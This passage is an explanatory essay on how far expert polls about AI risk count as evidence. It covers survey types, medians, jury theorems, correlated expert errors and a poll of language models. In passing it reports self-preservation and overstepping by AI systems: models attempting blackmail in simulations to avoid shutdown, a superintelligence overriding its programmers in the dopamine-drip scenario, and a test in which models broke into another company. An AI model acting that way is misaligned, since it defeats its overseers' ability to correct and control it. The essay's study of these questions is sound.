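# Expert polls as evidence about how AI systems will behave

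## What expert polls about AI ask, and how their results are used

An expert poll systematically collects experts' answers to set questions. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of the experts build, train or study AI systems for a living, and the questions concern how fast the technology will advance, what future systems will do and how much harm they might cause. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers answered, and the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was about 5%. People who disagree about how AI systems would behave often cite such figures. Whether the figures can settle these disagreements depends a good deal on what the experts could know.

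### A dispute about a checking routine

One disagreement older than the ESPAI concerns a scenario in which programmers build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, and instruct it to make people happy. The AI concludes that the surest method is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, and does so over the programmers' protests. The psychologist Gary Marcus sketched a version in the *New Yorker* in 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, published a variant in which people sit contentedly in jars.

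Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that the whole family of scenarios is incoherent. A machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and in these scenarios its programmers would be telling it that it had. To carry on, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore also described a safeguard, "checking code" that compares what the AI is set to do with what the programmers say they intended.

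Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, considered such a routine in 2011 and thought it was a very good idea, but one that could fail. An AI with a preference for satisfying its programmers might satisfy them more completely by rewiring their brains than by correcting its code. Programmers can also make mistakes in an instruction to "do what I mean", as they can in any other instruction. Loosemore replies that an AI that must ask before acting would also have to ask before rewiring anyone. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer forum version of his paper, adds that the AI would skip the question only if its designers had ranked efficiency above everything else, and that they could easily rank it lower. A reader's comment beneath that version comes close to the central disagreement, suggesting that the AI might understand perfectly well that its programmers meant something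 else and have no reason to care, because it pursues the goal as they coded it.

Loosemore cites no poll, but he does appeal to practice and opinion. He writes that real developers build sanity checks into their systems "all the time", says he feels that most laypeople are incredulous about the scenario, and ends by urging the AI community to condemn the scenarios. In a poll, a thousand working engineers could report whether they use sanity checks, and could judge from experience whether they could write a routine that consults the programmers. But none of them has seen whether that routine would restrain a superintelligence. The answers to all three questions would be percentages, and would look much alike in a newspaper.

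### Five kinds of claim

A behavioural claim is a claim about what an AI system does, or would do, under stated conditions. It may concern behaviour people have already observed, the result of an experiment nobody has yet run, or behaviour under conditions nobody has created. Pollsters also ask experts about feasibility claims and risk claims, making five kinds of claim in all.

Observed behaviour is mostly a matter of record. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Investigators can use logs to establish what happened there, and polling experts would add little. But experts do sometimes disagree about how to describe the same models. When the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% answered that artificial general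 intelligence (AGI) already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The questionnaire defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

Experts can predict the results of experiments that have not yet been run. In a programme on AI risk, TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentioned reports of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors in controlled simulations to avoid being shut down. Experts can predict now how often next year's models will do the same in the same simulation, and the experiment will show whose predictions were accurate.

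A feasibility claim is a claim that someone can build a system or a safeguard with a given ability, with or without a date. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 3.9% thought that nobody can build it. The claim that programmers could write Loosemore's checking routine is also a feasibility claim. Building the system or safeguard proves such a claim. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because another team may succeed.

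The dopamine drip scenario, in which people put a superintelligent system in charge of human happiness and then object to its plan, is untested. It has never occurred, and nobody has reproduced it in an experiment. Experts asked about it must reason from theory or from how weaker systems have behaved in other circumstances.

Finally, a risk claim concerns how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes several that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting exercises, put to its expert panel in May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. To answer, a respondent has to combine beliefs about what developers can build, how the systems would behave, who would misuse them and what governments would do in time. Two experts can therefore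 give very different estimates while agreeing entirely about how a system would behave, or the same estimate despite disagreeing about it.

Questionnaires often also include questions about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can hold this preference for many reasons. In the Cybernews poll, most respondents saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, and these risks have little to do with machines that ignore their programmers.

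### Types of poll

A one-off survey gives a large group of people a single questionnaire. It is cheap and can reach thousands of people, but they usually answer quickly and without hearing one another's reasons. Each round of the ESPAI is a one-off survey.

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one. The summaries let good arguments spread, although some experts may move towards the middle of the group's answers simply because they have seen them.

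A repeated panel, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people more than once, so organisers can tell whether results shifted because members changed their minds or because the membership changed. LEAP's organisers asked members to compare AI's likely impact with that of past technologies. Among experts who answered in both the first and eighth waves, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

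Forecasting tournaments add competition and scoring to polling. Participants give probabilities for events with fixed deadlines, and organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. For events too distant to score, organisers must use a substitute, such as rewarding participants for predicting what other forecasters will say.

Interviews and open letters are borderline cases of expert polls. An interviewer can ask experts to explain their answers, which a tick-box form does not allow, but the answers are hard to tally unless everyone is asked the same questions. An open letter has one fixed text and no alternative answers. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, from International Business Times, quotes a 2023 statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority". The number of signatories shows how many people endorsed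 that statement, but not how many read it and declined to sign, or how likely any signatory thought extinction was.

### Medians, degrees of belief and track records

Most headline figures are medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 20% because it is raised by the one very high answer. IFLScience confused the two when it reported the 5% figure from the 2023 ESPAI as a mean. A forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, correctly gives it as a median.

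Neither figure measures how far apart the experts are. That requires a measure of spread, such as the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey of researchers on extinction or extreme disempowerment, in which the median was 10% and the quartiles were 1% and 25%. Hanania takes this to mean that the field cannot agree on anything.

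An expert who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% is expressing a degree of belief, since nobody can count how many past civilisations survived the invention of superintelligence. Roughly, the expert finds extinction as credible as drawing a red ball from an urn that holds ten red balls in a hundred. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of an essay from 2024, accepts forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises LEAP, but it objects that estimates of extinction from AI rest on no validated model and may be no more than guesses. If that is right, a poll can still accurately record what experts believe, but it is unclear how much those beliefs are worth. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts,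 three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a further group said that too little is known for any estimate. A median of the numerical answers would leave that last group out.

Degrees of belief can still be tested against enough events. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred separate events, about ten should occur. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses the psychologist Philip Tetlock's rule for such tests, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. It also discusses why the rule fails for extinction, which would leave nobody to check the forecast. Survival would be weak evidence for a low estimate, because it is only about 1.3 times as probable if the chance of doom is 1% as it is if the chance is 25% (0.99 divided by 0.75).

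A superforecaster is a person whom researchers have chosen for a record of accurate forecasts. That record is evidence of skill, but most of the forecasts were about politics and economics over fairly short periods, not about how AI systems will behave.

Some of LEAP's results are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that some other event happens. For example, LEAP's median expert gave the catastrophe described above a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid.

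### Poll numbers in the debates of 2026

As evidence of danger, Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view among researchers in AI Impacts' survey is something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if development continues. The survey's questions also covered severe disempowerment, so his paraphrase is narrower than what the researchers answered. Other 10% estimates refer to quite different events, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports two of them close together. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, thought a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable. In a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance, without further safeguards, of an event within five years that causes over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A large enough financial loss would meet that definition even if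 nobody died.

Some of the most widely repeated numbers do not come from polls. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives that deadline correctly, but the summary above it changes this to "this decade" and attributes the estimate to "researchers" rather than to one person. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also moved the deadline to 2030, four years away instead of ten.

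People who think the fear is exaggerated can also cite polls. The Irish Times compared a group of nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, with a study involving 89 superforecasters and other experts, which gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer, but that everyone is guessing. Part of the gap comes from the questions, since the first covers an extra century and includes outcomes short of extinction.

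The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) makes a similar contrast between a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the LEAP experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. This time the higher figure is for the narrower event. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity, which includes extinction, so extinction can't be the more probable of the two over the same period, and the disagreement is, if anything, wider than the figures suggest.

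Both camps can find support in LEAP's results. Insider.gr found a "dose of optimism" in the superforecasters' 0.88% for the same catastrophe by 2050, but remarked that even their 0.1% by 2030 was far from reassuring. In the same wave, the organisers also asked about a much smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave that 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters thus gave a lower probability than the experts for the catastrophe but a higher one for the smaller event. A writer who quotes only one of the two questions can make them seem like either the more optimistic group or the more pessimistic one.

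Low figures are also weak evidence against regulation if the forecasters expected regulation. A comment beneath Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict the technology. In LEAP's written answers, at least some of the panel expected warning events to bring protective mandates before deaths reached a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts don't show that mandates are unnecessary, because these panelists already assumed there would be mandates.

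## What agreement among experts proves

How strongly a poll supports a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the poll's result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, a person should multiply their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio. Someone who starts at even odds and learns of a result with a ratio of 3 should move to odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. A result with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's belief, however many people answered the poll.

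Suppose pollsters ask 1,000 engineers whether the checking routine that Loosemore proposed would restrain a superintelligence, and 600 say yes. Suppose also that each engineer has a 60% chance of being right and that their errors are independent. An engineer then says yes with probability 0.6 if the routine would work and 0.4 if it would fail, so each yes multiplies the odds that it would work by 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. The 400 noes cancel 400 of the yeses and leave 200, so the whole poll multiplies the odds by 1.5²⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁵. Someone who had put the odds at a billion to one against the routine would now have to be practically certain that it works.

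Nobody should be that sure about a superintelligence because of a 60–40 vote, so something must be wrong with the assumptions. First, the result depends heavily on how accurate the engineers are. If they are right 51% of the time, the same vote gives a ratio of about 3,000. At 50% the ratio is 1, and at 40% the poll is overwhelming evidence that the routine would fail.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

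The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet explored similar assumptions in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If the members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the group's chance of reaching the right answer rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each member is right 60% of the time, a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a group of 101 about 98%. If each member is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and the group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

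Both premises are doubtful for claims about advanced AI. Engineers have never been able to check their expectations against a superintelligence, and their experience with ordinary safeguards could mislead them all in the same direction. After twenty years of working with programs that never try to get round their own checks, an engineer may expect the next program to be the same. Experts can also err the other way, since someone who has spent years thinking about hypothetical disasters may expect one from every design.

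Independence is even harder to defend, since AI researchers learn from the same textbooks, read the same papers and follow the same arguments online. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Suppose every expert relies on the same experiment, which is occasionally misleading. Whenever it misleads, most of them are wrong together, so their votes are correlated. We could restore independence by considering only the occasions when the experiment misleads, but each expert is then more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the competence premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest result that larger groups are more reliable.

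### The effective number of experts

How much more reliable a group of experts is than a single expert depends on how much their errors overlap. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For a poll, this smaller number is the effective number of experts.

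The simplest case takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, such as how often next year's models will attempt blackmail in a given simulation. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero, all have the same variance σ², and any two of them have the same correlation ρ. To find the variance of the experts' average, we add up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divide by n²:

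variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If k experts were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, k equals n. With perfect correlation, k is 1. In between, k can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer.

| Respondents | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
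| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, 1,580 respondents provide about as much information as five independent experts, and the last 1,480 together add the equivalent of about a fifth of one expert. A later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), offered an intuition for what its subtitle calls "the surprising Clemen and Winkler result".

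Each expert's error can be split into a part that all the experts share and a part that is the expert's own. Averaging cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. Pollsters can't see the shared part, because it moves every answer by the same amount and they see only how much the answers differ. A wide spread of answers therefore doesn't prove that the experts' errors are independent, and a small margin of error shows only that the pollsters have measured opinion precisely. To estimate ρ, researchers would need the same experts' answers to many questions whose true answers later became known. The 0.2 used here is only an illustration.

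The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it translates only roughly to yes-or-no votes. With that caveat, we can redo the engineers' poll with five independent experts instead of 1,000. A 60–40 split becomes three votes to two, and the one-vote margin reduces the likelihood ratio from 1.5²⁰⁰ to 1.5. Someone who started at even odds should move to 60%. If all five experts agreed, the ratio would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the same person should move to 88%.

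A contrived example shows how rough the translation is. Suppose that all the engineers copy a single colleague on one question in five and judge independently on the rest. The correlation between any two votes is still 0.2. But a 600–400 split could occur only on a question where they judged independently, so the full ratio of 1.5²⁰⁰ would apply. A unanimous vote would almost certainly mean that they had copied, and would be no stronger evidence than one engineer's opinion. The pattern of dependence therefore matters as well as its average strength. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers both numerical and yes-or-no cases in which experts share some of their information, and also reports surprising effects.

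### When another expert adds evidence

A layperson has no way to measure ρ, but may know something about how the experts came to their opinions, and philosophers have concentrated on this. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a person who has heard one expert, X, endorse a claim and then learns that another expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio from X's endorsement by a further factor:

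P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is 80% whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and X plus a thousand of them provide no more evidence than X alone.

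A second expert's agreement adds evidence if that expert would have caught some of the first expert's mistakes, even if the two are not completely independent. The second expert might have run a separate experiment, or listened to the first's reasons and looked for flaws that the first had missed. An engineer who dismisses the dopamine drip scenario because a famous researcher ridiculed it is a non-discriminating reflector, someone who would repeat the researcher's view whether or not it was true. So is an engineer who accepts the scenario because a famous researcher warned of it. An engineer who has built a small checking routine and watched a model try to get around it has some evidence of their own. All three engineers count equally in a poll that asks only for a yes or no.

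Goldman also argues against simply counting experts on each side when they disagree. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. He gives the example of creationists, who would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, that Goldman's formal case for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that going by the numbers is often more defensible than Goldman allows. One reason to take this seriously is that people choose whom to follow. If engineers tend to copy reliable colleagues, then many of them copying X is some evidence that X is reliable, even if none of them has examined the claim. In Goldman's terms, these engineers do discriminate a little, because they are more likely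 to follow X if X is usually right. The disagreement is then partly about how well real followers choose. Coady still finds an important truth near Goldman's principle in the economics of information cascades, where people sensibly copy the choices they see and don't reveal their own information, so the first few choices can settle what everybody does.

*Belief dependence* (2019) gives a test that readers can apply before seeing any results. If it was certain in advance that two or twenty experts would reach the same conclusion, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them alone. If pollsters questioned only the staff of an institute founded to prevent AI catastrophe, or only people who had signed a letter calling the danger a myth, most readers could guess the answers. Readers should learn less from a poll's total the more confidently they could have guessed the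 answers.

### When consensus comes from knowledge

Agreement can also be good evidence when the experts are not independent. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that Goldman's test undervalues groups whose members discuss a problem critically or divide the work. These members depend heavily on one another, yet we often have good reason to trust their conclusions. Miller suggests asking what best explains an agreement. He argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each to a greater or lesser degree: the members share standards of evidence and basic concepts, varied lines of evidence all appear to support the conclusion, and the people who accept it are socially diverse.

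AI researchers share much of their mathematics and many experimental methods, but they tend not to share definitions of the terms used in the questions they dispute. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI for his respondents as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Cybernews questionnaire's definition required only that a system perform as well as a well-trained person. Two polls could therefore report the same percentage for "AGI" even though their respondents were judging different kinds of system.

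Polls have particular trouble meeting this condition. Miller discusses the philosopher Steve Fuller's distinction between a consensus that a group forms together, using common standards, and an accidental one, in which individuals reach the same belief separately and for their own reasons. Fuller's standard example of an accidental consensus is agreement among randomly chosen survey respondents, because pollsters do not check that everyone understood the question in the same way. Miller agrees that an accidental consensus cannot be based on knowledge, though he thinks shared methods and formalism are enough to avoid one. On this view, a poll can show that researchers agree, but we need other evidence to tell whether their agreement is based on knowledge.

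Formal consensus statements are not necessarily better evidence than polls, because they can hide disagreement. Miller cites a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation, in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that if they appeared divided, physicists would claim authority over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. An anonymous poll might have exposed the split.

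People with different biases can still reach the same wrong conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller attributes the mistake's persistence to several unrelated causes. An eminent scientist's 1954 paper had seemingly refuted the theory that bacteria were responsible, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little interest in promoting a cure by a single course of antibiotics when they could sell patients antacids for years. Barry Marshall, who favoured the bacterial theory, eventually infected himself to support it and later shared a Nobel Prize.

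The consensus on climate change meets Miller's second condition, on varied evidence, which no agreement about superintelligence could do at present. About 97% of climate scientists accept that human activities are partly responsible for recent warming, according to *Consensus versus Unanimity* (Dellsén, 2021). Several kinds of data with different sources of error support that conclusion. Ocean instruments record heat building up. Satellites and weather balloons show the upper atmosphere cooling while the lower atmosphere warms, which extra greenhouse gas should cause and a brighter sun should not. The isotopes in atmospheric carbon point to fossil fuels as the source of the increase in carbon dioxide, and laboratory measurements show how that gas absorbs infrared radiation. A fault in the ocean instruments would not affect the isotope measurements. All of this evidence would exist even if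 nobody had ever polled climate scientists, and the 97% is mainly a convenient summary of it for people who cannot assess it themselves.

Separate laboratories can study a claim about current models by running the same simulation, examining logs from real use and inspecting the models' internal workings. If these methods give the same result, a poll in which most researchers accept it is backed by evidence. No comparable evidence exists on whether a superintelligence would heed its programmers' objections, because that scenario is untested.

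### Autonomy and dissent

Miller's account leaves open how far experts should defer to one another. Dellsén (2020), in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, calls experts autonomous to the extent that other experts' positions do not directly influence the positions they take in their professional role. An autonomous expert can still listen to colleagues' arguments and may even privately believe the colleagues are right. A doctor giving a second opinion exercises much the same autonomy by setting the first doctor's diagnosis aside.

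Dellsén's central claim is that, other things being equal, agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to the truth. He measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept a hypothesis by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He then compares two groups that differ in dependence but match in two other respects. Their members are individually just as likely to accept the hypothesis, and the groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true. By Bayes' theorem,

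P(hypothesis true, given agreement) = P(hypothesis true) × P(agreement, given that it is true) / P(agreement)

Both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true. The more autonomous group agrees less often overall, so its agreement is better evidence for the claim.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but objects to the requirement that the groups agree equally often on truths. More dependent groups agree more often in general. If they agree no more often on truths, all the extra agreement must be on falsehoods, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In a made-up example, a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and an autonomous pair of experts both accept it 30% of the time, while a dependent pair both accept it 40% of the time. If each pair both accept it in half the cases where it is true, then it is true 83% of the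 time when the autonomous pair both accept it and 62.5% of the time when the dependent pair do. If instead the pairs both accept it equally often when it is false, in 10% of such cases, the autonomous pair's figure is still 83%, but the dependent pair's rises to 87.5%.

Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, for a different reason. Experts who think for themselves examine a hypothesis from more critical viewpoints, so the group is less likely to accept a mistaken one. This works only if their viewpoints differ to begin with. Ten identical experts, each deciding alone, would in effect check the same evidence ten times. A thousand machine-learning engineers who formed their opinions without consulting anyone might therefore add little to what the first few had said. A few people from computer security, psychology or accident investigation could add more, if they knew enough about the systems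 to judge them.

Dissent can therefore make a consensus more credible. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that for a layperson an expert consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. In the extreme case of the engineers who sometimes all copied a colleague, any disagreement proved that they were thinking for themselves. Dellsén makes a related argument in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018): if experts argue openly over one issue, non-experts have more reason to trust them on the matters where they agree. AI researchers argue openly about extinction, so they evidently feel free to contradict one another. That should raise our confidence in whatever they do agree on, but it doesn't support either side on extinction itself.

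### Shared errors among AI researchers

There is some indirect evidence that AI researchers make the same errors as one another. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Between May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey, and the results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues over the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then predicted what share of their peers would agree.

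Some predictions were far off. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average prediction was 47%. Other predictions were too low. 82% wanted more use of insights from neighbouring disciplines, compared with a prediction of 53%, and 88% thought researchers were too focused on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, compared with a prediction of 65%.

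Part of the pattern probably comes from uncertainty. Average predictions for the 32 statements ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%, as we would expect if many people were unsure and guessed near the middle. But uncertainty cannot explain everything, because the statement on scaling had the least support, yet respondents expected ten others to have less. The question had a definite answer and was about their own profession, but on average they overestimated agreement by 30 percentage points.

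Misjudging colleagues' opinions is different from misjudging AI, but it matters because people who defer to the prevailing view have to guess what that view is. A researcher in 2022 who went along with the supposed enthusiasm for scaling would have been deferring to an opinion that few colleagues held. On risk, Michael and colleagues found that respondents predicted their peers' views accurately. The respondents predicted that 56% of their peers would call understanding AGI a significant priority, and 58% did. They predicted that 37% would find it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century, and 36% did. Both true figures were within the range where most of the guesses fell anyway, so this accuracy is weaker evidence of insight than it looks.

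Field looked for another kind of shared error, in what researchers had and hadn't read. He asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. Only 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The more familiar people were with it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. There was a similar gap for scalable oversight, methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the idea, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

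Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Engineers who have never encountered the argument that a system might resist being switched off, for example, cannot have rejected it on its merits. If Field is right, many sceptical answers share the same error and are weaker evidence than their number implies.

The other possible explanation is self-selection. People who already fear AI seek out the literature on its dangers and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the subject far-fetched read something else. Similarly, people who know the technical terms of astrology best are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but this doesn't show that astronomers are sceptical because they haven't read enough about it. If so, the concerned experts are the ones who share a source of error, because they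 have read the same small body of work and were disposed to accept it. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer.

His data cannot settle the matter. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that may come from the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample and were far more familiar with the ideas and far more worried. Of all respondents, 51% expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, so many had evidently encountered the idea without knowing the term.

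A randomised part of the survey gives more direct evidence on whether scepticism comes mainly from ignorance. Field assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth a news article that avoided the subject. If ignorance were the main cause, a good introduction to the arguments should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the texts were short and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

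Field also found that certain beliefs tended to go together. Respondents who expected AI systems to remain tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could switch them off and that the risks were exaggerated. Others expected systems to develop their own drives and took catastrophe seriously. If a poll finds majorities for three such related statements, all three may reflect one general outlook, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

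### Money and reputation

Shared interests can also lead experts to the same error, and they are often among the easier causes for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded trials of more promising drugs. Still, a reader who knows that company-funded studies are nearly always favourable should learn much more from an unfavourable one than from another favourable one. Testimony has a high likelihood ratio when the witness would be much less likely to give it if it were false than if it were true.

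It is hard to say whether an employee of an AI company who warns of catastrophe is speaking against their own interest. The employee may have a salary and shares that would suffer if governments restricted the technology, which is a reason to play down its dangers. But a warning that the company's products could overpower humanity also implies that they are extraordinarily capable, which may appeal to investors.

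Safety researchers also have a stake in the answer, because their grants and jobs depend on donors and governments taking the danger seriously, and someone who has spent a career on a problem has reason to think it important. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from the fellowship programme that funded it. None of this shows that Field or the researchers are wrong. Academics, who made up 73% of the respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey, compete with AI companies for staff and influence. In that survey, 77% of respondents agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field's direction. That may well be true, but the academics among them had a motive to say so even if it were false.

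Reputation can have much the same effect as money. A young researcher may keep quiet about the risk of extinction if colleagues regard it as science fiction, or hesitate to call it exaggerated if they regard it as obvious. Anonymous polls remove some of this pressure when people answer, but they can't undo its earlier effect on what those people chose to read and whom they took seriously.

These biases may sometimes cancel out in a large and mixed sample, but the ulcer case shows that unrelated interests can also bias people in the same direction. An executive raising money, a safety group seeking donations and a professor applying for a grant all stand to gain by agreeing that AI will soon be enormously powerful. Their agreement on that claim is therefore weaker evidence than the differences between them would suggest. When they disagree about how such a system would behave, at least that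 shared incentive can't explain all their answers.

### A poll of language models

A November 2026 poll of AI systems found close agreement among respondents with very little independence from one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question taken word for word from the 2023 ESPAI. It asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 human researchers who answered the same question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models also largely agreed on the cause, with 88% of answers naming loss of control over AI.

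Kauk himself says that the models' answers are not independent judgments, and suggests that they reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the later training that shapes how models respond. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published expert polls and a great deal of commentary on them. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Treating the models as independent experts would make their mean answer of 10.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, look like the most precise estimate of existential risk ever produced.

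Suppose the true risk were 1%, but people had still written everything they have written about AI. Models trained on that text would probably still answer about 10%. They would probably also answer about 10% if the true risk were 30%. Because the answer is nearly as likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, which means it barely helps us tell the two apart, and polling another 241 models would not change that.

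Merely repeating published opinion does not obviously explain two findings. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive. Newer models agreed more closely with one another and gave wider uncertainty ranges. Kauk considers whether the more capable models have begun to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but newer models may just share more training data. One test he suggests is to train models without the published estimates and see whether they still answer 10%.

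## Who answers

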